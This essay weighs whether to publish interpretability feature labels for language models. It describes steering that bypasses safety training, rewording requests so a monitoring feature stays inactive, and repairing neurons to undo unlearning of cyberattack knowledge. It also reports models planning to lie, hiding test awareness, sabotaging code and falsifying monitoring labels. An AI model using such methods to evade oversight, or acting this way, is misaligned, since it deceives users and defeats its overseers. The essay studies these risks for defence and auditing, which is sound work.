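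In this example, the model was fully in character and still mostly accurate only at steering strengths between about 0.5 and some point below 1. If dangerous features behave the same way, someone who wants correct technical instructions has to stay within a similarly narrow range, and may not be able to tell which facts the steering has corrupted. That is some protection, but one feature and one question about a galaxy are too little evidence to tell how much.

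Accuracy also matters little for some harms. An abusive message or a fraudulent email works even if the model has forgotten unrelated facts, such as the size of Andromeda. When Templeton and colleagues turned up a feature for scam emails, Claude wrote one, which its safety training would normally have prevented. Turning up a feature for secrecy led it to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. When a feature for hatred and slurs was turned up, Claude alternated between writing racist text and condemning itself for it, so its training still had some effect. In all three cases the model did roughly what a reader of the label would have predicted, which makes this the best-supported step in the chain.

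The pirate experiment also showed a weakness in how researchers measure steering. At a strength of 1.4, the answer got every fact wrong but still scored high, because Claude was judging only style and coherence. A developer who tested a dangerous feature with the same kind of judge could mistake a steered model that was fluent but wrong about everything for a capable assistant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that asking the judge to check facts as well, or scoring facts separately, would solve this problem, but they expect that others may remain.

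Their dictionary has a cluster of features for slightly different kinds of behaviour, and they caution that they had not yet checked whether steering with each one has a different effect. A label written from passages describes only when a feature fires, so a developer that judges danger by labels alone could worry about a feature that does very little when raised and overlook an innocent-sounding one that does a lot.

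### Harms that need no steering

Top-activating examples are excerpts from existing text, so publishing them republishes that text. The examples for Claude 3 Sonnet came from public collections, but those for a Los Angeles feature still include telephone numbers and an email address. The model can also generate personal details. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of the code-error feature on a correct program, the false error message that Claude generated contained a real person's name, which they removed before publication.

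A dictionary built on conversations is more sensitive. Goodfire trained its Llama SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Most of the harmful features it found related to graphic descriptions of criminal content, and McGrath and colleagues traced them to parts of that collection. They mention this to explain the features, not as a privacy problem. But a developer that took its examples from private conversations would be publishing pieces of them, and the harm would fall on the people who typed them, whether or not anyone steered the model.

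Labels could also weaken safety checks. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, call one version of this problem leaking the alignment test set. If researchers publish powerful tools for detecting deception, organisations may train their models against those tools. The models would then pass the known checks while remaining deceptive in ways nobody had thought to check, so Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some evaluations in reserve.

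Hobbhahn and Chan's argument covers only developers who train models. People sometimes extend it to outsiders who want to avoid a monitor, a system that watches a model's activity for signs of misuse, and this extension is plausible. If a company used a biological-weapons feature as an alarm, outsiders could learn from the published label that the model had such a feature, but not that the company was monitoring it. They could then reword a request until the feature stayed inactive if the model had open weights, because they could measure the feature's activity, but with a closed model they could only guess which wording would work.

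Hobbhahn and Chan also suggested that future models might read about the methods researchers use to study them. They expected models to be able to browse the internet, understand descriptions of how they work and learn how people measure their safety, and they doubted that any filter would keep out all such material. Labels are ordinary text, so models could read them too. To use them, a model would need to connect a published description with its own activity and then change that activity, and Hobbhahn and Chan offered no evidence that any model can do this. They considered both this risk and the leaked test set much less important than the possibility that interpretability speeds up AI development.

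### Whether labels speed up capability research

Capability research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has a reason not to publish findings that would speed it up, even if no one could misuse them directly. For how Anthropic weighs safety in publishing, Templeton and colleagues referred readers to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says that Anthropic generally does not publish capability research because it does not want to speed up progress. The essay classes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, as "alignment science", the study of whether AI systems behave as intended. The policy on capability research would therefore not by itself have kept the labels private.

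That classification is useful only if research into how models work can be separated from research into making them better. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability might improve capabilities. It might directly produce an insight that makes models better, inspire someone else's improvement, or provide tools that let developers check more quickly whether a change to a model has worked. They found no case of the first. For the second, they found two capability papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. (Induction heads are parts of a model that notice when a word has appeared before and predict whatever followed it last time.) Apart from those two papers, they credited interpretability with very few gains.

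They did not find this record very reassuring. They thought interpretability was probably about as useful for capabilities as for safety, so it may have done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good at anything. One contributor to their post, who signed as Lucius, said that proper safety work would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected that level of understanding to carry a high risk of massive improvements in capability. A commenter compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs.

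Others thought the worry was exaggerated. One commenter argued that publishing speeds up interpretability much more than capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities. The interpretability researcher Stephen Casper pointed out that most existing ways of making models easier to interpret also make them worse at their tasks. Nanda thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone build a more capable model without improving anyone's understanding. He thought more indirect effects were too hard to predict and that worrying about them would paralyse the field.

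One commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who accepted that interpretability tools would probably improve capabilities too. 1a3orn would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone easily able to look inside their models, than six months later without the tools. People who believe that six months could decide whether humanity survives would make the opposite choice, so much of the disagreement is about how much a few months matter.

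Later evidence has not settled the dispute. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly out of concern about H3, an alternative language model design that critics saw as a product of interpretability research. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, who had discussed the matter with Hobbhahn at the time, later wrote that he knew of no real capability advance from any paper that credited interpretability, and certainly none that persisted in larger models. He also thought that a single lasting advance could have a very large effect, so a run of failures is little evidence about the next case.

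On the other side, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, attributes "numerous fundamental improvements" to years of research on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to others. The essay acknowledges that much of this research was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, unlike the structured work usually called interpretability. But if informal study of models' internal workings has already improved them, more systematic study could too.

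Labels for one model's features are much narrower than a discovery about how all models work. Hobbhahn and Chan rated projects that only add evidence for a known finding as very low risk, and thought that techniques for detecting things inside a model carried less risk than insights that might change how people design or train one. A list of labels is mostly low-risk by these standards. If it helps capability research at all, it is probably as a tool. Qwen's team used feature descriptions to write better safety training examples, and a developer could try the same with mathematics or programming examples.

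Publishing would give that advantage to everyone who trains the model further, but nobody has measured how large it would be. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few publications to account for most of the effect, good or bad, and warned against assuming that a major publication will go well because five minor ones did. So harmless releases for small models are weak evidence that releasing a dictionary for a frontier model would be harmless.

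### The marginal-risk test

The harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The expected harm from misuse is the likelihood of each kind of misuse multiplied by the damage it would do, summed over all kinds. For labels, the added misuse matters most, because so much is already possible without them. Suppose that 1,000 people want an open-weight model to write fraudulent emails, and 900 of them can already get it to do so. If a label helps 20 of the other 100, publishing it adds 20 cases of misuse, even if 300 of the 900 also use it for convenience. Counting all 320 users would greatly overstate the harm the label causes.

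Goodfire applied a version of this test in December 2024. McGrath and colleagues wrote that releasing SAEs for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that." Steering can bring out or suppress what a model has learned but adds no new knowledge, so a weak model limits the harm its labels can do. Goodfire promised to track these risks and develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

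In its 2023 essay, Anthropic had reasoned similarly about training dangerous properties into models in order to study them. It thought this was unlikely to carry serious risks with small models but saw obvious risks with more capable ones, and it did not plan to do such research on models that could cause serious harm.

Goodfire's argument still holds for the release it was written for, since the labels for Llama 3.3 70B do not become more dangerous when someone else publishes a better model. It does not necessarily apply to the open-weight models of 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed nearly as well as the American frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models jointly tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks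 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Goodfire's premise matters most in biology. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The model outscored all the human experts on tests of expert-level knowledge. It also did well on agentic tasks, though SecureBio found those results less conclusive. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review commissioned by the British government, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. If the gap in biology is about the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-5.5's scores by the spring of 2027. High scores on knowledge tests do not show that a model could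 help someone make a weapon, but by then anyone calling a model "not sufficiently capable" would need evidence for that model.

Anthropic (2026) asks for that kind of evidence in its position on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that these models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers can do little to restrict or monitor their use and cannot withdraw them after release. He worries especially about biology, where a capable model might help an attacker quickly while defences take years to build. But he opposes banning open-weight models and thinks mandatory tests before release should determine whether a particular model adds risk. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics have accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business, which Amodei denies. The case for tests doesn't depend on trusting his motives, since the results could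 also show that an open model is safe to release.

Goodfire's conclusion could still be right for a different reason. People can already remove the safeguards on open-weight models without labels, as WXXI News reports. So if an open model knows enough to be dangerous, most of the danger comes from releasing its weights, and labels add little to what a determined person could already do. Unlike Goodfire's reason, this one doesn't depend on the model being weak, so it holds better as open models improve. It also makes the decision about labels less important than the decision about weights, which the developer has usually made before anyone trains a dictionary for the model.

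There are at least three situations in which labels could still add something.

- **Hosted steering.** A company can let people steer a model on its own servers without giving them the weights. Users then cannot remove the safeguards themselves, but they could search the labels for a harmful feature and turn it up. Labels probably add more risk here than with downloadable weights, although the company can see what users do and can block a feature.
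- **Safeguards that are harder to remove.** Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which may make open-weight models safer. If methods like this worked, steering with published features might become one of the easier ways around them. Steering could not restore knowledge that a model had never learned.
- **Behaviour that safeguards don't cover.** Removing safeguards makes a model willing to answer. A feature for secrecy or flattery changes how it treats the person it is talking to, and someone building a manipulative chatbot might want exactly that. They could also simply instruct the model to be manipulative, and nobody has compared the two approaches.

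In all three situations, the relevant comparison is between people who have the labels and people who have everything except the labels. Developers already make similar comparisons for whole models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tests whether a Meta model could contribute to two possible catastrophes, the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. The model consistently did as well as or worse than similar open models, including Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Because people can already download those models, releasing another that is no more capable adds little.

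If every developer compares its new model with the latest open ones, the baseline rises with each release, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that doesn't appear in any single report. This is less of a problem for labels, because the natural baseline is the same model without them. A developer could give two groups of testers the same weights and vectors, give only one group the labels, and measure how often and how quickly each group produced a chosen behaviour. None of the developers discussed so far has reported such a test, so estimates of what labels add are based on reasoning.

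Research papers usually deal with the matter much more briefly. Some machine-learning conferences ask authors what safeguards they have put in place for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. In several 2026 papers on SAEs, the answer is "not applicable" or that the release carries "no meaningful misuse risk". These answers are probably correct for an SAE on a small open-weight model, but readers can't tell from them whether the authors considered what someone could already do with the model or simply assumed that a research tool was harmless. A handful of papers is also too small a sample to show how most researchers in the field would answer.

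## What broad publication gains, and the replies

A developer that expects its labels to add little harm still has to ask whether anyone would gain from their publication. There are four arguments for wide publication. Outsiders can catch wrong labels. Auditors and defenders need labels for the same features that worry a developer. Small groups cannot afford to label large models. And a developer that keeps its labels private remains the only judge of its own model. The same experiment often supports both an argument and the reply to it.

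### Catching wrong labels

In October 2024 the research group Transluce published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's open-weight models. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, reported that the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, show in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that one of these neurons pushes the model toward the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of that neuron does not mention John.

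The description covers when the neuron activates. Password crackers and Gospels have almost nothing in common as subjects, so a model that looks for a shared topic will struggle. But the same word comes next in both cases, which Shone and Dunlap could see because they also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They needed the published description to know what it left out, and the public weights to check it.

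The usual scores would probably not have shown this, because they measure only how well a label predicts when a neuron or feature fires. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner offer preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. A label written from top-activating examples contains no information about those connections.

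Smaller corrections happen on public websites. On Neuronpedia, one feature of an SAE for the same Llama model has two labels. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled it "harmless". A visitor then requested another label, and OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the feature is active when the model outputs the word "harmless". An auditor looking for where a model decides that a request is safe would be much more interested in a feature for harmlessness than in a feature for one word. Anyone who downloads the model and the SAE can test which label is better.

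Arguments about published examples work in much the same way. Cammarata had shown what the neurons he studied respond to, so Neel Nanda could say that several still looked polysemantic to him.

One reply is that this kind of checking depends on open weights. People who see only the labels and examples for a closed model can't test a label on other text, or find out that it omits a neuron's effect on the output, as in the case of John. Another reply is that publication only makes checking possible, and someone still has to do it. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labeled a feature in a small Gemma model "negative descriptors associated with harmful or immoral actions" at the request of a bot, and the page has no comments. A few corrected labels are little evidence about the accuracy of a dictionary with millions of them.

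Correcting the labels also helps everyone who uses them, including anyone who wants to steer a model into harmful behaviour.

### Safe-SAIL and its 1,758 labels

Auditors look for dangerous behaviour and defenders try to block it, so general-purpose labels are of limited use to them. They want labels for violence, fraud or weapons, the ones a cautious developer might withhold. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a team mainly from Alibaba and Zhejiang University, set out to produce such labels for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and published all of them. Their paper, *Safe-SAIL*, first appeared in 2025 and then in the Findings of ACL, a publication of the main conference on computational linguistics.

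The team faced a problem of cost. Dangerous subjects are rare in ordinary text, so most SAEs have few features for them, and how many depends on the SAE's settings. Labelling every feature of every candidate SAE in order to pick the best would have been far too expensive. The researchers therefore devised a test that needs no labels. They took queries about politics, pornography, violence and terror, and had a language model rewrite each one without the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. This gave them 10,000 pairs. For each feature they calculated

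freq = (pairs in which the feature fires on the original but not on the rewrite) / (all pairs)

A feature for violence should fire on many violent queries and few of their rewrites, so its freq will be high. A feature for question marks fires on both versions, so its freq will be close to zero. The researchers rated each SAE by how many of its features had a freq above 0.25 and, separately, by the average freq of all its features.

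They then compared SAEs with different values of k, the number of features that can be active at one token. All were trained on the output of the neurons in layer 17, near the middle of the model. To see whether the test had predicted anything, they also labelled the safety-related features of each SAE.

| k | Reconstruction error | Features with freq above 0.25 | Safety features found by labelling | Average label score |
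|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 | none |

The quick test ranked these five SAEs correctly. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, would have been a poor guide, because the SAE that best reproduced the model's activity had no safety features. Weng and colleagues think this is because dangerous subjects make up a small part of what a model represents. When an SAE can use many features at once, it devotes them to common concepts.

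The SAE with k = 200 found the most safety features, but its labels had the lowest average score. The researchers preferred breadth. That seems the right choice for an auditor, who can check and rewrite a poor label but can't investigate a feature that isn't in the dictionary.

The team labelled only features that passed thresholds for both precision and recall. Suppose a feature fires on 40 of 100 violent queries and on 10 of the 100 rewrites. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its recall is 40/100, or 40%. The team then collected passages from 200,000 texts, of which 25% were risky, 10% were unrelated to any risk and the rest came from The Pile. A reasoning model read samples from several levels of a feature's activity, not only the strongest, and wrote the label.

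Weng and colleagues scored the labels by dividing each text into segments and asking a model only whether the feature would be active in each one. This cost 55% less than the usual token-by-token prediction, and they report similar results. A label's score is the correlation between the feature's predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

Label scores varied widely depending on which model wrote the labels. DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged 0.33, and 80% of them scored above 0.2, the level above which the team considers a feature's behaviour interpretable by humans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's averaged 0.29, with 72% above the threshold. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 0.19, with 43% above it.

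Even the best of these scores are modest. One in five of DeepSeek-R1's labels fell short of the threshold, and a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a feature's activity. Auditors can use such labels to decide where to look, but the labels are not reliable enough as full descriptions of what a feature responds to to base an alarm on without further testing.

The finished collection has 1,758 safety-related features with labels and scores. Of these, 309 relate to pornography. They come from five layers spread through the model and include features for platform names, slang terms and patterns in web addresses. The team also released a tool that shows which safety features are active at each token of any text a user enters, with their labels and scores. In the team's example, the query "Can I sell my daughter" activates a feature for trading in an early layer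 and one for human trafficking in a later layer, and the model refuses to help. The team released so much because earlier releases had usually explained only a small set of features.

One objection to publication is that a feature that detects violent text can also help produce it. This objection is weak for Qwen2.5-3B because the model is small and anyone who can run the SAE already has the model's weights.

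The method may matter more than the labels. Alibaba's team trained its SAEs on queries and responses about its four dangerous subjects, and so obtained features that a general dictionary would probably lack. Somebody else could do the same with text about a subject the team left out. Politics is also a difficult case because a feature that helps a platform find incitement could help a censor find dissent, and neither would need to steer the model.

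### Neurons as detectors and as controls

Alibaba's team had to train its SAEs before it could label anything. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a defender could skip this training and use the neurons that a model already has, and published the results on 23 November 2026 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. People can therefore use the neuron's activation as a detector or add its vector to steer the model. In Shone and Dunlap's study, either an AI agent running on Claude or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open-weight models based on their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what their vectors contribute to the output. Since the descriptions were only one of three sources of evidence, the study doesn't show how much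 they contributed on their own.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They would therefore be most useful against a new kind of abuse, before a defender has collected any examples. For steering, the neurons did about as well as methods that require training.

So an untrained neuron is usually second best for monitoring a model and about as good as the alternatives for steering it. Steering could help a developer make the model more careful or a user make it less careful. Both would start by searching the same descriptions and would use the same vector, possibly with the opposite sign.

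An older preprint, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), illustrates how close the two uses are. It describes a detector that reads the activations of certain neurons and predicts whether an answer will be harmful before the model writes it, so that the model can refuse. The neurons that matter for safety overlap heavily with those that matter for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern that helpfulness training produces makes the model less safe, while the pattern from safety training makes it less helpful. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports that about 5% of neurons in several widely used models are safety neurons. A list of those neurons would save both defenders and attackers from examining the other 95%.

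#### Finding hidden behaviours

The clearest gain for auditors came from comparing models. Shone and Dunlap took models that had been deliberately fine-tuned to have a fault and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the models had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more generally, or subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. Shone and Dunlap traced the trained behaviour to particular neurons and built auditing methods that find it from the weights.

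They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If that holds widely, descriptions written for an open-weight model would still be useful for auditing the many fine-tuned versions of it. This would be an advantage of publishing them, since people often rely on models that someone else fine-tuned.

#### Knowledge that only seemed to be gone

The study's most detailed published figures come from its last experiment. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public versions of models that other researchers had put through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous material. The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be useful for a cyberattack. On the standard version of the test, the models' accuracy had fallen toward chance, while their general performance held up.

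Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the researchers also compared the probabilities a model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

In the models with the best unlearning scores, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stayed quiet on other text. Their activity added noise that spoiled the answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Other methods seemed to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end, which also damaged its handling of ordinary text. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing.

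A developer might sincerely believe that its model has forgotten how to attack computers, and an auditor could use a list of the altered neurons to show that it hasn't. But someone who wanted to restore the ability could use the same list to find which neurons to repair.

How much that would help an attacker depends on what else is public. Restoring a neuron presumably means copying its old values from the original model, and someone who has the original doesn't need to repair the altered one. The list would matter more if a developer released only the altered version. An attacker might then try switching off the noisy neurons, though the experiment, as reported, restored them. As Infobae points out, the study did not test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out an attack, and it did not cover Anthropic's commercial models.

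### Steering a model toward refusal

Steering can also make a model safer. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft tried this with Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2024). They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. To find features for refusal, they needed only one handwritten prompt, a request for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They found five features that were active while the model refused and that affected refusal, and used one, number 22373, for their main experiments.

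The researchers fixed that feature's strength at a high value throughout. They also added back the part of the model's activity that the SAE had failed to reproduce, so that the SAE's errors would not affect the result.

They tested the steered model on two collections of single prompts, some dangerous and some that only sounded dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" They also had GPT-4o try to gradually persuade it to give harmful answers in conversations of up to ten turns. A conversation might begin with the history of the Molotov cocktail and work up to instructions for making and using one. They ran 90 to 110 conversations for each of five harmful goals, which included malware and false claims about vaccines.

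Steering made Phi-3 Mini refuse more of the dangerous prompts and resist harmful requests better in the long conversations, even though Microsoft had given it extensive safety training. But it also refused more harmless requests and did worse on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. Excessive refusal doesn't explain the lower test scores, because the model never refused a test question. The researchers saw a similar drop when they steered with an unrelated feature, so the damage seems to come from this way of steering rather than from the refusal feature.

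This loss of quality matters more to a developer than to an attacker. A company that steers its model toward refusal makes it slightly worse for every user, all the time, but someone who steers a downloaded copy toward harm may need only one usable answer and can try again if the first is nonsense. O'Brien and colleagues mention parallel work by Shabalin and others, who weakened refusal in the same model to jailbreak it. Neither team needed a developer to publish labels, because refusal is easy to provoke, which makes the features behind it easy to find.

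Phi-3 Mini is an old model, and its results may not carry over to larger ones, but later work has found the same trade-off in other forms. In Goodfire's pirate experiment, a month after the Microsoft study, a much larger Llama model got facts wrong as steering grew stronger. In 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team avoided part of the problem by steering only to produce bad examples for training, so the finished model didn't need steering. Shone and Dunlap's result also removes the need for an SAE, since it steers with neurons.

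This progress has mostly made steering easier to apply and less resource-intensive, which helps defenders but helps anyone else with the weights just as much.

Auditors sometimes steer a model toward bad behaviour on purpose. McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes a project with the company Haize Labs that used feature steering to probe models for weak points. This practice, called red-teaming, requires testers to act as an attacker would, so a release that withheld every feature capable of causing harm would deprive them of the features they most need.

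### What small groups can afford

Publishing also saves other people money. A university laboratory or a small charity may be unable to produce labels for a large model, even if the weights are public. Google DeepMind gave this as one of its reasons for releasing *Gemma Scope*. Safe-SAIL provides a little more evidence, since a team backed by Alibaba found it too expensive to label several SAEs for a model of only 3 billion parameters. The comparison of label writers also supports this, because a group that could afford only QwQ-32B would have got far fewer usable labels than one that could run DeepSeek-R1.

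But labels are getting cheaper to produce. Transluce generated its descriptions with an 8-billion-parameter model it had fine-tuned for the job, and Choi and colleagues call the process inexpensive. They also released the model so others can write descriptions the same way. Tigges and colleagues published an atlas of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that anyone can browse. Neither project had to train a dictionary first.

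Cheap labels weaken both the argument that small groups depend on developers and the argument for withholding, since small groups and attackers can produce labels themselves. For small and medium-sized open-weight models, a developer's decision to publish or withhold labels therefore matters less each year. It matters most for open-weight models so large that few people can run them, such as DeepSeek R1. A published set of labels for one of these models could save a small group or a poorly funded attacker more work than either could do itself.

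But an auditor surveying a model for hidden behaviour needs labels for as many of its features as possible, while an attacker who knows what he wants may need only one feature. O'Brien and colleagues found the feature they needed with a single prompt. A full set of labels therefore probably saves an auditor more work than it saves an attacker who can run a few prompts through the model.

This advantage has limits. It assumes that the attacker has some technical skill and wants a behaviour that is as easy to provoke as a refusal. An attacker who doesn't know a model's capabilities may also want to survey them.

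### Who else can judge the model

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic built the tool behind this finding, ran the audit and chose which excerpts to publish. There is no sign that it reported the results unfairly, and a company that wanted to look good might not have published them at all. But if the tool's descriptions had revealed something worse, nobody outside Anthropic could have found it by running the tool on Claude. People who want more openness object to this arrangement however well a company behaves, because a developer has commercial reasons to think well of its own model.

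Publishing labels would only partly solve this. Outsiders would still have to take a closed model's labels on trust. A developer could publish 10 million labels and leave out the awkward ones without anyone outside being able to tell. Publication does break the monopoly for an open-weight model, since anyone can repeat the work or do it differently.

Outsiders can also judge closed models without feature labels. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each assessed the alignment of the other's models and published the findings. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists that exercise and a July 2026 study of frontier models from several developers, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Investigators can see such behaviour without looking inside a model. The blog also lists AuditBench, a public set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, on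 which anyone can test an auditing method before trusting it.

These alternatives cover different parts of the problem. An exchange between two competitors is better than self-assessment, but both must agree to it, and the public sees only what they choose to report. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour, but the results are less informative when the model identifies the situation as a possible test, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. AuditBench can show that a method finds hidden behaviours in models where those behaviours are already known, but looking for them inside Claude or GPT-6 Astra requires access to those models.

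Even so, outsiders can learn from published labels what the developer was looking for, which no behavioural test would show. Alibaba's team counted pornography, politics, violence and terror as its safety domains. Anthropic's researchers highlighted features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, backdoors and biological weapons. Readers can compare the two lists, ask why politics is on one and deception on the other, and look for what both left out.

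## Removing features before release, and what removal misses

A developer can redact a dictionary by removing the features it considers harmful and releasing the rest. Goodfire did this for two of Meta's Llama models and, unusually, reported how much it removed. Its figures are easy to misread. Even a perfect filter would change only the dictionary, because the concepts stay in a model that people have already downloaded.

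### Choosing what to remove

The developer first has to decide what counts as harmful. In September 2024, Goodfire opened a website where people could chat with Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's small models, and steer it. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Goodfire filtered out "a significant portion" of the harmful features, sample passages, and user messages and model answers that violated the content categories of its API, the service through which other software uses the model. It did not list the categories.

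Companies write content policies for text, and the categories in them fit features badly. A rule against graphic violence can settle whether a message is acceptable, but a feature for violence may also fire on war reporting and crime novels. Failing to remove a harmful feature is more worrying than removing a harmless one. A passage about planning a surprise party breaks no content rule, yet it might activate a feature for secrecy, and increasing the activation of such a feature made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie to its user. A developer that works only from a content policy will tend to remove features for unpleasant subjects and keep the ones that change how a model treats people, so it would also need a list of behaviours.

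The next step is screening, which a model does because nobody can read tens of thousands of features closely. The model reads each label, preferably with the examples, and flags features that match a category. Labels alone are a weak basis for this. On Neuronpedia, feature 45,033 of Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B has the label "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which lists a fashion house, the German for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for trees. The label has no score. A filter that read only this label would pass the feature, whatever it does.

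A wrong label that looks sensible can be worse than an obviously bad one, because people are less likely to question it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in one of Google's Gemma 2 models whose automatic label was about expressing knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. An agent wrote 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, ran them through the model and revised the label, repeating this several times. The best labels all mentioned informal French, which the original label had missed. If the original label had instead missed something a developer wanted to withhold, a filter that relied on it would have let the feature through.

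The agent's overall record is harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the labels, a revised label ranked above the original for 79% of 300 features. But each original was compared with up to four revised labels, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence than the percentage. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), whose title describes a similar mismatch, repeats earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses.

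Some features have no describable trigger. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. They also found a slight tendency for features with poor labels based on activating text to be easier to explain by their effect on the output. A harmful feature of this type would pass a filter that checked only labels and examples. To detect it, a developer would have to increase its activation and read the model's output.

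Developers can also screen features without labels. Weng and colleagues used pairs of harmful and harmless queries, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent compares each feature's activity across groups of prompts. The features that the agent kept for the harmful content group were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on random ones. This screening catches features with bad labels, but only for harms that someone thought to write prompts about.

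### Hiding a label, withholding examples, deleting vectors

After people have reviewed what the filter flagged, the developer has to decide what to do with each harmful feature.

Hiding the label is the mildest option. It keeps the feature out of searches of the developer's own labels, but the examples remain, so anyone can read them and write another label, or have a model write one for a fraction of a cent.

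**Withholding the examples too** still leaves the encoder and decoder vectors. For an open-weight model, these are enough to measure when the feature fires, to steer with it, and perhaps to label it. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 models to describe a feature from its decoder vector alone. At an early layer of the largest model, the descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52% of 1,000 features that already had good labels. At the last layer they tried in the smallest model, the descriptions agreed for only 4 to 6%. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because Neuronpedia's labels are themselves guesses from examples. Still, withholding examples hides much less in some layers than in others.

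**Deleting the vectors** is the only one of the three methods that removes both the detector and the means of steering. Other features in the dictionary keep working because, in the design Goodfire described in 2024, the SAE calculates each feature's strength separately.

These choices are nearly equivalent for a closed-weight model. Outsiders have neither the vectors nor the activations, so hiding a feature's label and examples hides everything they could have learned about it.

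### Goodfire's 30% and 3.5%

In December 2024, McGrath and colleagues reported that Goodfire had removed about 30% of the features in its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% of those in its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Both figures include dead features as well as harmful ones, and the company did not say how many of each it removed, so neither figure measures the share of features that were harmful.

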